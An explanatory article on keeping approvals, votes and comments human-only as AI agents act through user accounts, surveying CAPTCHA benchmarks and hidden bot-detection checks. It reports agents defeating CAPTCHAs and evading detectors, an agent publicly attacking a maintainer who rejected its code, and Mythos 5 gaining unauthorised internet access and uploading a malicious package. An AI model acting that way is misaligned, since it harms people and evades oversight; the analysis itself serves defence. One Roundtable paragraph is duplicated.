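# Keeping oversight signals human-only as AI agents gain user accounts

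## What makes an oversight signal human-only?

An oversight signal is an approval, review, vote, rating, comment or report that others rely on as a check. For example, a company releases a software update because a second engineer approved it, and a traveller books a hotel because earlier guests rated it well. Some of these signals, such as an accurate bug report, are just as useful if a program produced them. Others are human-only signals, which count only because the people relying on them believe a person gave them.

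Online, that belief usually rests on an account. A service records that an account approved or voted, and everyone else infers that its owner did so. Renée DiResta writes in *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* that for about thirty years, people generally assumed they were dealing with other people. Platforms supported this assumption with small obstacles such as phone-number checks and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software).

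AI agents make it harder to infer from the name on an approval that the named person gave it. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions in software, such as browsing, writing code or sending messages. Agents now have their own accounts and also work inside the accounts of the people they serve. An approval under a person's name may therefore come from that person, from an agent following that person's instructions, or from an agent that nobody told to approve anything.

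### Three everyday cases

Programmers on a shared project usually propose edits in a pull request, which a colleague reviews before the edits are added to the main code. SLSA's *Source*, part of a public specification for securing the way organisations produce software, requires at its highest level that two "trusted persons" agree to every change in the protected versions of the code. It defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. The aim is to stop one insider from altering the software alone. A program's approval would not prevent this, because the insider could be running the program. A "trusted robot" may have a standing exception to the two-person rule, for instance to move code from one project to another, but the exception does not make it a reviewer.

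Public comments on proposed rules are a less clear-cut case. The US Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to let the public respond to a proposed rule with "data, views, or arguments" and to consider what is relevant in the responses, as the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, explains in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021). A good argument can improve a rule whoever wrote it. The Act doesn't require agencies to weigh the number of comments, as Marcum and Paine note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026). But the press and the public read the total as a measure of feeling about the rule, and for that purpose a comment counts only if a person sent it.

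Such totals have been badly wrong before. The 2017 repeal of net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic, drew more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, according to Communications Daily's *Panel Delays Recommending Agencies Limit Some Comments* (2021). ACUS later recommended that agencies let people flag comments that others had submitted in their names and ask for those comments to be removed.

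Many organisations have one employee prepare a payment and another release it. This follows the rule of separation of duties, under which whoever proposes an action may not approve it. If the approval comes from a script that the first employee controls, only one person has made a decision, even though there are two log entries. The person requesting the payment must also be real. DiResta recounts how an employee of the engineering company Arup wired roughly $25.5 million to criminals after a video conference with deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people, posing as his chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee was real and acted deliberately, but he relied on the word of colleagues who were not on the call.

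Muse, Meta's personal agent for consumers, uses a simpler version of the payment check. It asks its user before it makes a purchase or sends an email, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). Engineers and lawmakers call this arrangement a human in the loop, meaning that an automated process may not take certain steps until a person approves them.

### Four facts behind one account

When an approval arrives from a person's account, readers tend to take it as showing four things together:

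- the account belongs to a real person;
- that person counts only once;
- a person is acting now;
- that person looked at the matter and decided.

Any of these can hold while the others fail. The terms of service of GitHub, a widely used site for hosting and reviewing code, show what rules alone can and cannot establish. Under the version in force since April 2026, a human must create each account, and automated registration breaks the terms. One person may keep no more than one free account, plus one free "machine account" for automated tasks, and only one person may use a login. But opening a free personal account requires only a valid email address; even a real name is optional. The terms set out what should be true of an account and who is responsible when it is not, but they are not evidence that it is true. A rule about accounts also cannot establish whether a reviewer read the code.

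When an oversight signal depends on how many people are behind it, having a real person behind every account is not enough, because one person may control many accounts. Using many accounts to pose as many people is called a Sybil attack. DiResta uses the term "Sybil collapse" for the point at which one human can run a thousand convincing agents, so that comment dockets, ratings and petitions no longer show how many people hold a view. Counts can also be wrong for more ordinary reasons. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, found that reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed change to federal grant rules when the true figure was about 164,000. The General Services Administration, which runs the website, changed the comment form and relabelled the count in September 2026. Code review involves fewer people, but counting them correctly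 is just as important, because the project needs to know that the approver is not the author under another name.

An account can also act while the one real, distinct person it belongs to is asleep. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) separates authentication, which confirms an identity, from authorisation, which determines what that identity may do. Even when a service does both correctly, neither shows whether anyone is at the keyboard. Once a person logs in, the service treats what arrives through that session as the person's own doing.

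A person's presence does not show that they exercised judgement. People can sign documents without reading them, and did so before AI agents existed. SLSA partly addresses this problem by requiring that reviewers approve the final version of a change and that the system show them clearly what accepting it would do. These requirements give reviewers the means to decide properly, but do not show that they did so.

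The everyday cases depend on the four facts to different degrees. A tally of public comments must count real people, each only once, but it can include people who only glanced at a campaign's form letter before signing it. A payment release depends heavily on the approver's attention at the time. Code review, at least in SLSA's strict form, requires all four facts.

### How agents come to have accounts

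Some agents work under names that identify them as software. GitHub's AI, Copilot, writes and reviews code changes under its own name, so anyone who opens the page can see that software was involved. Since August 2026, it can also give automatically requested reviews of changes written by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent (GitHub, 2026). Machine accounts apply the same idea more broadly. An individual human sets up the account, accepts the terms on its behalf and is responsible for its actions, and the account may perform only automated tasks.

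Other agents use ordinary accounts, registered by the agents themselves or by someone else, whose status doesn't distinguish them from human accounts. DiResta describes one called MJ Rathbun that presented itself as a scientific coder. It submitted a pull request to matplotlib, a popular charting library, and after the maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected the change, it published a blog post attacking him personally. The post's complaint suggests that Shambaugh had recognised the contributor as an AI agent. The account gave him a name and a history of activity, but the human who had created the agent was difficult to identify and never had to take responsibility.

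In the remaining route, a real person gives an agent access to their account through a delegated credential, which is a password, login session or token that lets the agent act in the person's name. In a hypothetical case that South and colleagues use to illustrate the difficulty, a physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the physician's basic credentials. The portal treats the agent as the physician and opens every patient record, including a video assessment that the text-only agent cannot process. The agent produces a diagnosis from the text alone, with a routine caveat that the physician overlooks. Because the login was valid, nothing triggered a human review of the video.

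This kind of access became a mass-market product in late 2026. OpenAI's Dots assistants can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through the accounts and services a user opens to them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported in December that OpenAI had extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20-a-month plan. The expansion also covered the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, and Dots are on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise customers, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

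More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts with Meta's Muse agent in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data showing that just over 3 million people were giving Muse at least one prompt a week a few weeks after the launch. Neither figure measures how many people let the agent act in accounts where others rely on the user's approvals or votes.

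Figures for web traffic as a whole are larger and harder to interpret. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports an estimate by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare that bots made 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026. The security company Thales put bot traffic at 53% and said bots overtook people in 2023. No firm sees the whole web, and there is no standard way to measure bot traffic. Most AI-driven traffic still comes from crawlers that collect training data, which do not vote or approve anything. Agents that click links and fill in forms are more relevant. The security firm HUMAN measured 7,851% growth in their traffic over a year, but that doesn't measure their share of the total.

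Services disagree about whether to admit such agents. The restaurant-booking service Resy has made clear it will delete the accounts of people who use these agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta plans to connect Muse to the password manager 1Password so that the agent can use its owner's existing logins.

### One approval, three kinds of account

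Suppose a software project accepts a change only after one person other than its author approves it. Ana writes a change that her colleague Ben would normally review.

Projects on GitHub can enforce such a rule, and GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* confirms that authors cannot approve their own pull requests. In effect, GitHub also treats a person who has Copilot write code as one of its authors. If Ana did this, her approval would not count and another reviewer would have to approve, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* explains that this keeps the review independent.

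An approval now appears on Ana's change. What it supports depends on the account behind it.

| Approving account | Belongs to a real person | Person counts once | Person acting now | Person looked and decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as an agent's | No, though people answer for its use | No person to count | No | No |
| Ordinary, registered by an agent | No, despite appearances | No | No | No |
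| Ben's own, open to his agent | Yes | Yes, if Ben has only one | Unknown | Unknown |

An approval from a labelled agent misleads nobody, but it means that approval is no longer a human-only oversight signal. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), Copilot has been able to give approvals that count towards a project's required number since September 2026. The feature is off by default. Administrators who turn it on can limit it to certain files, and new edits cancel Copilot's approval just as they would cancel a human reviewer's. The administrator's decision is a human one, but it was made beforehand, about a class of changes, and perhaps without ever seeing Ana's.

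An ordinary account run by an agent leaves a record that looks just like a person's, and the record supports none of the four facts. It does not even establish that the approver is independent of Ana, because one party could control both accounts in a very small Sybil attack. Permissions limit the danger, because many projects count approvals only from accounts that have permission to change the code. GitHub lists other approvals separately, and they don't affect whether the change goes in. An unknown account therefore matters only after a maintainer has given it that permission, and the project then relies on the maintainer's earlier belief that a trustworthy person was behind the name.

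An approval from Ben's own account is the hardest to interpret, because much of what the record implies is still true. The account is his, he is a real colleague, and he is not Ana. But the entry looks the same whether Ben read the change and told his agent to submit the approval, told it a month ago to approve anything routine, or gave it no instruction about approvals and it approved the change while clearing his notifications. DiResta uses the term "attribution collapse" for this kind of uncertainty, in which observers can no longer tell whether an agent is acting as a person, on behalf of a person or instead of one.

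Ben's assistant may have prompted him before sending the approval. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sending a comment and editing a record among the actions that may require additional review, but users can set default permissions, which range from reading only to "Allow all". Muse requests confirmation before emails and purchases but completes some "low-risk" tasks without sign-off, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent*. Whether Ben saw a prompt before his approval went out depends partly on settings in a product that the project does not run, and the approval carries his name either way.

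## Can CAPTCHA puzzles still tell people from agents?

Websites usually place a CAPTCHA in front of a single step, such as opening an account, logging in or sending a form. The site treats a solved puzzle as a sign that the visitor is a person. *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security* (2003), by Luis von Ahn and colleagues, explains that the test should use a problem that people find easy and programs cannot yet solve. *HLL* (2026), by Song, Su and colleagues, describes how puzzles have since moved from distorted text to dragging, clicking and visual reasoning. These newer puzzles still depend on people solving them better than software does.

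Passing a CAPTCHA is evidence of a person only while programs can't solve the puzzle. Once a program can, the puzzle looks the same and the site keeps recording passes as before, even though some may come from programs. Von Ahn and colleagues accepted this, arguing that anyone who broke a CAPTCHA would at least have solved an open problem in AI, which would help researchers more than the site.

A CAPTCHA puzzle gradually loses its value as agents get better at solving it. Suppose equal numbers of people and agents each try a puzzle once. If people pass at rate *h* and agents at rate *a*, people account for *h* / (*h* + *a*) of the passes. When people pass 95% of the time and agents 1%, that share is 99%. If agents improve to 70%, it drops to 58%, even though people pass as often as before.

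Distorted-letter CAPTCHAs were the first type to fail. They worked because neural networks could not read them, but models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude now can with little trouble, according to *Perceptual Gaps* (2026). A 2023 study presented at USENIX Security compared people's results with published attacks. Where the two could be compared, programs were 85–100% accurate and people 50–85%, according to *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. These programs were typically built for one kind of puzzle. Since 2025, researchers have also tested general agents, which have to work out an unfamiliar puzzle in a browser and then operate its controls.

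### What general agents scored

Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) made 225 puzzles of 20 types for *Open CaptchaWorld*, including counting objects, fitting jigsaw pieces and clicking icons in order. People solved 93.3% of them. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40.0%, and the next best solved 25.0%. If people and copies of the best agent had attempted the puzzles in equal numbers, people would have supplied about 70% of the correct solutions.

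The best agent score, 40.0%, is imprecise because the agents tried each puzzle type only once. It represents about eight solved puzzles, so one more or one fewer would have changed it by five percentage points. The gap between people and agents is also partly a result of selection, because the team chose puzzles that people find easy and agents find hard. They left out distorted text and simple image recognition, which ordinary programs already solve.

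Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* instead tested three models released in 2025 on a deployed product, Google's reCAPTCHA v2, which asks visitors to pick out the squares of a grid that contain, for example, traffic lights. On Google's demonstration page, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 60% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56% and GPT-5 in 28%. GPT-5 did worse largely because it spent so long reasoning, and selecting and deselecting the same squares, that the puzzles timed out.

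Each trial could include several puzzles. Roundtable told the agents to stop after five, but they often continued, making 388 attempts in 75 trials. Success on individual puzzles was lower and depended heavily on the type. The three models passed fixed grids of nine pictures between 22.7% and 56.3% of the time, but none passed more than 1.9% of the time on sixteen-square grids, where one object can spread across several squares. Roundtable's testers found the sixteen-square grids easiest themselves, though they did not measure this. Roundtable builds products for proving that a user is human, so it has a commercial interest in showing that CAPTCHAs are weak.

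Neither test shows how often a visitor would meet each kind of puzzle. *MirrorCAPTCHA* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates this. The team sent an agent to the sign-up and login pages of about 10,000 prominent websites, and it found CAPTCHAs on 2,095 of them. They sorted these into 18 types, assembled 1,000 puzzles and weighted each type by how often someone following links at random would come across it. Two kinds of picture grid account for about 71% of the total weight.

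Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best general model on this measure, with 40.22%, while a smaller model that the team had trained for the task reached 49.57%. Gemini's scores varied widely by puzzle type, from 96.67% on simple arithmetic to 14.67% on sixteen-square grids and zero on six types that its browser software could not operate. On the sixteen-square grids, it usually chose most of the right squares but seldom all of them. In both this benchmark and Roundtable's test, agents were weak on a type of puzzle that makes up about a third of MirrorCAPTCHA's estimated encounters.

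Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a specialised model against each of the 20 categories of puzzle in *MCA-Bench* and compared how well the categories held up. The 4,000 test puzzles are all synthetic. The benchmark is meant to show which designs are vulnerable to a purpose-built attack, so its results do not predict how a general agent would do when it meets a CAPTCHA during another task.

### When the actions have to fit the answer

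HLL, released in June 2026, is the most detailed of these tests. Song and colleagues ran eight models on ten families of puzzle in a simulated browser. The families are:

- typing distorted text;
- clicking icons in order;
- clicking parts of a photograph in order;
- moving a slider to close a gap;
- fitting a jigsaw piece;
- choosing a missing patch of an image;
- restoring swapped tiles;
- rearranging a small board;
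- solving logic or arithmetic problems;
- selecting pictures by category.

Each agent looked at the page, took an action, saw the result and repeated this until it submitted an answer, ran out of steps or reached the limit of twenty minutes per puzzle.

In one variation, the researchers surrounded the puzzle with ordinary web content and misleading buttons. In another, they made five families harder, for example by requiring more precise movements or adding similar-looking options. For eight families, they also ran a version that checked the agent's actions as well as its answer. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

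| Model | Clean page, ten families | With distractions, ten families | Hard variants, five families | Answer only, eight families | Answer and actions, eight families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0 | 79.2 | 62.0 | 88.0 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8 | 65.8 | 24.0 | 71.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 37.0 | 65.8 | 26.3 |
| Grok 4 | 58.2 | 48.8 | 9.0 | 51.0 | 11.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4 | 26.0 | 6.0 | 29.6 | 5.0 |
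| MiniMax M2.7 | 20.2 | 20.8 | 10.0 | 11.9 | 2.5 |
| GLM-5V | 16.2 | 16.2 | 4.0 | 10.3 | 1.3 |
| Qwen-Max | 9.4 | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 2.5 |

On clean pages, Claude Opus 4.6 was close to perfect on most puzzle families. Its main weaknesses were clicking icons in order (55.5%) and rearranging the board (63.0%). Four of the eight models typed the distorted text correctly every time. Weaker models tended to misread the images, while mid-ranked models often recognised the right target but clicked or dragged to the wrong place. The strongest models' failures were mostly on puzzles that required tracking several steps.

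The clean-page and hard-variant averages cover different sets of families, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of the extra difficulty. On the five families that have hard variants, Opus's average fell from 97.8% in the clean setting to 62.0% on the hard variants, a drop of about 36 points. GPT-5.4 fell from 79.2% to 37.0% on the same five.

The check on actions lowered Opus's score far more than the hard variants did. The simulator logs the agent's clicks, drags, selections and moves, and a correct answer fails if the log is not consistent with having solved the puzzle. For instance, a jigsaw piece should have moved across the page to its place, and the board should have reached its final arrangement through legal moves. The check also looks for mechanical patterns of clicking and repeated identical mistakes.

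With this check, Opus's score fell from 88.0% to 23.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the lead with 45.0%. Opus had restored the swapped tiles in 96.5% of clean-page attempts but passed none with the check. On the board puzzle, Opus's score fell only slightly, from 63.0% to 60.25%. An agent's ability to find answers is therefore a poor guide to whether its record of actions will pass the check.

Some of the differences between individual scores are probably noise. An attempt that passes the stricter check must also have the right answer, so adding the check to a fixed set of attempts cannot raise the score. GPT-5.4's score on the tile puzzles still rose from 36.5% to 50.25% with the check, which was possible because the researchers ran the two settings as separate batches. The overall fall for Opus is too large to explain this way, but a ten-point gap on one puzzle family is weak evidence of a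 real difference.

Song and colleagues give no human score, which is the more serious gap. Without one, it is unknown how many people would fail the check on actions, and a rule that rejects three quarters of an agent's attempts is of little use if it also rejects many people's. The check tests whether the answer and the log agree, and software could in principle make them agree as well as a person could. It also does not reproduce the hidden checks of commercial services, which judge a visitor's browser, history or behaviour without showing a puzzle.

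### Newer models and the missing trend line

Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models than those in HLL's table, and early reports about them conflict. In September 2026 Anthropic described a test in which its Mythos 5 model gained unauthorised access to the internet and tried to register an account on PyPI, a public index of Python software. A CAPTCHA stumped it, Capelouto reported in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (2026). The puzzle asked for the shape that didn't match the others. The model repeatedly went over the same images until the puzzle expired, according to an account Schneier quotes in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (2026). At one point it also failed to recognise that the CAPTCHA had opened in a new window.

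The CAPTCHA puzzle delayed Mythos 5 but did not prevent the harm. The model still uploaded a malicious software package to a public database, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Rogue AI Agents Hate CAPTCHAs* (2026).

In the same month, GPT-6 Astra finished all 48 levels of *I'm Not a Robot*, a browser game by Neal Agarwal that parodies CAPTCHAs. An OpenAI engineer announced the result, according to Lausson's *« I'm Not a Robot »* (2026). The levels include finding Waldo in a crowd and parking a car, and some people cannot finish them. One reader of Schneier's post was stuck on level four because they could not tell what the game counted as a vegetable. But no website uses the game to screen visitors, and neither this single completed run nor Mythos 5's failure, also a single episode, gives a pass rate.

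Putting the benchmark scores in date order would not give a reliable trend, because the tests differ. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 25.0% on Open CaptchaWorld, 40.22% on MirrorCAPTCHA and 56% in Roundtable's test, using the same kind of browser software each time. Open CaptchaWorld excluded the text puzzles that agents find easy, while MirrorCAPTCHA included them and gave more weight to common puzzle types. Roundtable tested one CAPTCHA product and allowed repeated tries.

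The software that connects a model to the browser also affects its score. In MirrorCAPTCHA, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 7.77% through a browser framework and 23.58% when it controlled the mouse and keyboard directly. Time limits differ too, so an agent that needs fifteen minutes could pass in HLL but would run out of time on many live sites. The rise from o3's 40.0% in 2025 to Opus 4.6's 90.0% in 2026 therefore reflects both real progress and these differences.

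The closest thing to a repeat measurement is *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which uses Open CaptchaWorld's twenty puzzle types with 4,000 new test puzzles. Two human annotators solved 94.1%, while GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 49.4% and 69.2%. Again assuming equal numbers of people and agents, with every agent scoring 69.2%, people would supply about 58% of the passes, compared with 70% in the 2025 test. Part of that change may come from the new puzzles and from the more direct way the agents operated them.

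### Costs for attackers and for people

In February 2026, hCaptcha (2026) argued that CAPTCHA puzzles remain worthwhile because they make attacks slower and more expensive. Like other companies that sell CAPTCHAs, it does not claim that every agent will fail them. It uses many kinds of puzzle at once and withdraws or changes one when programs start to solve it more often. It says total attack volume regularly falls by 70–90% after a site installs its Enterprise product, even if the site already had other defences.

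This is a reasonable argument, and the constant replacement of puzzles is another reason to be careful with benchmarks, whose puzzles stay the same after publication. The figure is harder to assess because it is the company's own before-and-after comparison, with no similar sites left unprotected to show what would have happened anyway. The Enterprise product also includes hidden checks, so the puzzles may account for only part of the fall in attacks. And that fall doesn't measure how many of the remaining visitors are people.

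Puzzles can do more to protect a tally than to protect an individual approval, because an attacker needs many more passes to distort a tally. An agent that passes 40% of the time needs two and a half attempts per pass on average. Posting 100,000 fake comments on a proposed rule would therefore take about 250,000 attempts, each of which uses time and computing power and gives the site's operators a chance to notice. Someone who wants a single account from which to approve a colleague's code needs only a few attempts.

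People also fail CAPTCHAs. They failed about six or seven puzzles in every hundred in the two benchmarks that measured them, and far more often in the 2023 study. Each failure is a false positive, at least until the person tries again. 爱范儿 compares a good CAPTCHA to a bear-proof rubbish bin, which must keep out the cleverest bear and still open for the least able visitor. As software improves, it becomes harder to design a puzzle that blocks software but that the least able person can still solve.

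Making puzzles harder for agents is likely to affect disabled people first. A blind visitor cannot use a picture puzzle unless the site offers an alternative, and someone with a tremor may not be able to place a slider precisely. HLL's hard variants use smaller slider handles, tighter tolerances and less distinct images. These changes cut Opus's score by more than a third, but they would also make a puzzle harder for people with limited sight or movement.

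The benchmarks give little help in judging the effect. Wu, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that MirrorCAPTCHA leaves out the audio CAPTCHAs that some sites provide for accessibility. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) proposes new puzzles designed to stop agents and measures how long people take to solve them and how often they succeed. It says that accessibility still needs attention before real use, and suggests alternative formats, translation and adjustable difficulty. *Perceptual Gaps* explores pictures made of text characters and recordings with overlapping sounds. Each proposal looks for a new task that people can do and software cannot, so it would work for only a limited time, like the puzzles it would replace, and may exclude a different group of people.

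Excluding people distorts an oversight signal. If an agency put a difficult puzzle in front of its comment form, it might receive fewer automated comments, but it would also lose comments from people who could not solve the puzzle. The total would undercount those people, and nobody reading it could tell by how much.

### What a pass shows about the person

Attackers can pay people to solve CAPTCHAs for them, as 爱范儿 notes, and could do so even if no program could solve the puzzles. This problem is older than AI agents. A pass in that case shows that a person solved the puzzle, but not that this person owns the account or that the next thousand accounts have different owners.

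A site receives only the solution to a CAPTCHA, which may have come from the account's owner, a paid stranger or a program. The owner may also solve the puzzle and then leave an agent to do everything that follows. Benchmarks do not capture this kind of handoff, because they compare agents working alone with people working alone.

In the example of Ana's code change, Ben may well have solved a CAPTCHA himself when he opened his account. But his agent now works in a session that he logged in to, and the earlier CAPTCHA doesn't show who approves what in that session. Even if the project required a new puzzle with every approval, a correct solution would show only that someone or something had solved it at that moment, not that Ben had read Ana's change.

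## Can hidden checks of browser and behaviour tell them apart?

In a hidden check, a script on the page collects information while the visitor reads, types and clicks, and a detection service uses it to estimate how likely the visit is to be automated. The visitor has no puzzle to solve, so a site can repeat the check as often as it likes without interrupting anyone. In its guide to *reCAPTCHA v3*, a widely used hidden check, Google advises sites to run it on forms and individual actions as well as in the background of other pages. A project could therefore check the click that submits an approval, which a CAPTCHA at sign-up cannot do.

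### What the checks look at

Cloudflare's CAPTCHA alternative, Turnstile, begins with a series of small tests that gather signals about the browser without the visitor doing anything. Such tests are common. In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) visited the home pages of 10,000 popular websites. Of the sites they managed to scan, 46% checked for at least one unambiguous sign of automation. The real share is higher, because outside researchers cannot observe checks that run on a site's own servers.

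Checks can also draw on an account's history. Google sells a feature called Account defense, which learns the usual pattern of activity on a website and looks for departures from it. It can warn that a login looks like a takeover or that an account has an unusually high number of related accounts, which may indicate a Sybil attack. It can also report a "profile match", meaning that the user appears to be on a trusted device they have used on the site before, according to Google Cloud's *Detect and prevent account-related fraudulent activities on websites*.

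The third source is behaviour. On 13 July 2026, Cloudflare began rolling out a system called Precursor (Cloudflare, *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection*, 2026). It records pointer movements, typing rhythm (but not which keys the visitor presses) and whether the page is visible. It compares these signals with one another and adds to its assessment throughout the session (Elmore and Wolters, *Introducing Precursor*). Most older checks test a visitor only on arrival and trust everything afterwards (SiliconANGLE, *Cloudflare launches Precursor to catch bots by watching entire sessions*, 2026). Elmore and Wolters argue that software can now look human briefly but has more trouble doing so for longer.

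### From a score to a decision

The detection service usually gives the website a score. Cloudflare's *Bot scores* describes a scale from 1, when the company is quite certain a request was automated, to 99, when it is quite certain a person made it. Cloudflare labels scores from 2 to 29 "likely automated" and scores of 30 or more "likely human". A machine-learning model produces most scores from technical details of the request, the browser and the session.

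The website then decides what to do with the score. Cloudflare's customers write rules that block, challenge or allow requests by score. Google scores requests from 0.0 to 1.0 and suggests 0.5 as a starting threshold. It also recommends acting in the background rather than blocking people. A site might ask for a second proof of identity when a login has a low score, or send a risky comment to a moderator. This choice matters for oversight signals because a moderator can still publish a comment that the check wrongly flagged, but if the site discards it, the tally loses a real person's view.

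A high score does not always mean that a person acted. Google's score measures the risk that an interaction poses, and 1.0 means low risk and "very likely legitimate", according to Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for websites*. An agent buying its owner's groceries could reasonably count as legitimate. Google provides a separate code for interactions that match the behaviour of an automated agent, but only to customers who have added a billing account. A project checking whether a person approved something would need to look at that code as well as the score.

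### How often the checks caught agents

In Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, co-founders Mathew Hardy and Mayank Agrawal compared five hidden checks. They set up five tasks, including signing up, answering a survey and writing a product review. Three kinds of software attempted each task: scripted bots, which follow steps fixed in advance by a programmer; browser automation tools, which take control of a person's real browser; and AI agents. They tested each check on 150 sessions, ten for each combination of task and type of software.

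Detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%. Roundtable's own product had the highest rate, followed by reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha, with Turnstile and FingerprintJS Pro last. A website could therefore detect most automated visits or only about a third of them, depending on which product it uses.

Those rates are averages over all three kinds of software, and AI agents accounted for only a third of the sessions. A system that caught every scripted bot and automation tool but no agents would still have scored 67%. Even the leading product, which scored 87%, could have missed 40% of the agents.

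reCAPTCHA v3 seems to have done worse with agents than its overall result suggests. It did not detect ChatGPT agent filling in the sign-up form, while Roundtable's product did. Roundtable also wrote in *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet* that reCAPTCHA v3 "fails to detect AI agents using real browser environments", giving OpenAI's Operator agent as an example.

Mathew Hardy and Mayank Agrawal of Proof of Human had published an earlier comparison, *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, as co-founders of Roundtable. They ran 150 automated sessions against each of five systems, using equal numbers of scripted bots, browser automation tools and AI agents. The sessions covered five tasks, including signing up, answering a survey and writing a product review. Detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%. Roundtable's own product had the highest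 rate, followed by reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha, with Turnstile and FingerprintJS Pro last.

Hardy and Agrawal attributed the ranking to the evidence each system used. The top three checked behaviour as well as the device, while the other two relied mainly on the device and network. This is plausible, because an agent may work in an ordinary browser, where a device check would find little unusual. But five systems that differ in many other ways are too few to confirm it.

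hCaptcha's place in the top three may owe something to the scoring. hCaptcha shows a puzzle when its hidden check is suspicious or unsure, and Roundtable counted every such session as a detection unless the agent solved the puzzle. Many agents refused to try. Roundtable therefore called the hCaptcha result an upper bound. hCaptcha says that most visitors to its Enterprise and Pro customers' sites never see a puzzle.

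Benchmark results also go out of date, because they describe each product only as it was at the time of testing. Cloudflare, for example, retrains its model often enough that scores can shift, so it tells customers to review their rules periodically.

### Solving the same puzzle differently

Behavioural checks work only if people and agents act differently even when they get the same result. *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether they do. Three of the four authors, including Hardy and Agrawal, work at a company called Proof of Human, which is also the name of Roundtable's detection product. The study therefore has a similar commercial interest behind it, but it includes human participants and describes its methods in much more detail than the benchmark does.

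The team recruited 100 people online, kept the results of 97, and compared these results with 150 runs by agents, 50 each using GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People and agents did the same 30 short tasks in a browser, including two kinds of picture CAPTCHA. On the CAPTCHAs, the researchers found no significant difference in success between people and agents (p = 0.77). Chance alone would often produce a gap at least this large, but that does not prove that the two groups were equally good.

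The order in which people and agents clicked the CAPTCHA squares, and how often they switched between rows and columns, reliably distinguished the two groups. HLL's check on actions works on a similar principle, since it rejected correct answers that did not fit the recorded clicks.

The other tasks came mostly from cognitive psychology and covered memory, perception, planning and decision-making. In one, participants judged whether a rotated shape matched another shape or was its mirror image. In another, they repeatedly drew cards from four decks with different risks and rewards, and the researchers looked at whether they stayed with a deck after a win and switched after a loss. Each task took less than a minute, about as long as a CAPTCHA.

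Agents scored about as well as people on 13 of the 30 tasks. For each task, the researchers trained a program to tell the two groups apart, first from how participants had worked and then from their scores alone. They report its accuracy as an AUC, the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen agent as more agent-like than a randomly chosen person. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

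| Tasks | AUC from how participants worked | AUC from scores alone |
|---|---|---|
| 13 tasks with similar scores | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| 17 tasks with different scores | 0.87 | 0.80 |

Where agents and people scored alike, their scores were almost useless for telling them apart, but the way they worked still helped. This is good evidence that a CAPTCHA loses useful information when it records only whether the answer was right.

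The share of agents that a website would catch with an AUC of 0.88 depends on the threshold it chooses, and a website usually wants to flag very few people. If the results for people and agents followed bell curves of equal width, a test with this AUC would catch only about 35% of agents when it wrongly flagged 2% of people. Combining several tasks could raise that figure considerably, but would take more of each visitor's time.

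Training can narrow the difference between people and agents. The researchers tested a program of the same kind on three of the tasks, and it mistook at most 20% of each standard agent's runs for human ones. For Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on 10.7 million human decisions, the figure was 44%. For models that the team trained on a particular task, it was 66% on average, but only 20% when they were tested on a different task. Rmus and colleagues suggest that new tasks could keep the test useful, much as CAPTCHA companies keep replacing their puzzles.

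They also acknowledge that their human participants were few and came from a single recruitment service, so the study defines "human-like" by how those people behaved. Someone who moves the pointer with a head tracker or fills in forms by dictation may behave unlike any of the 97 participants, and the checks could mistake that person for an agent.

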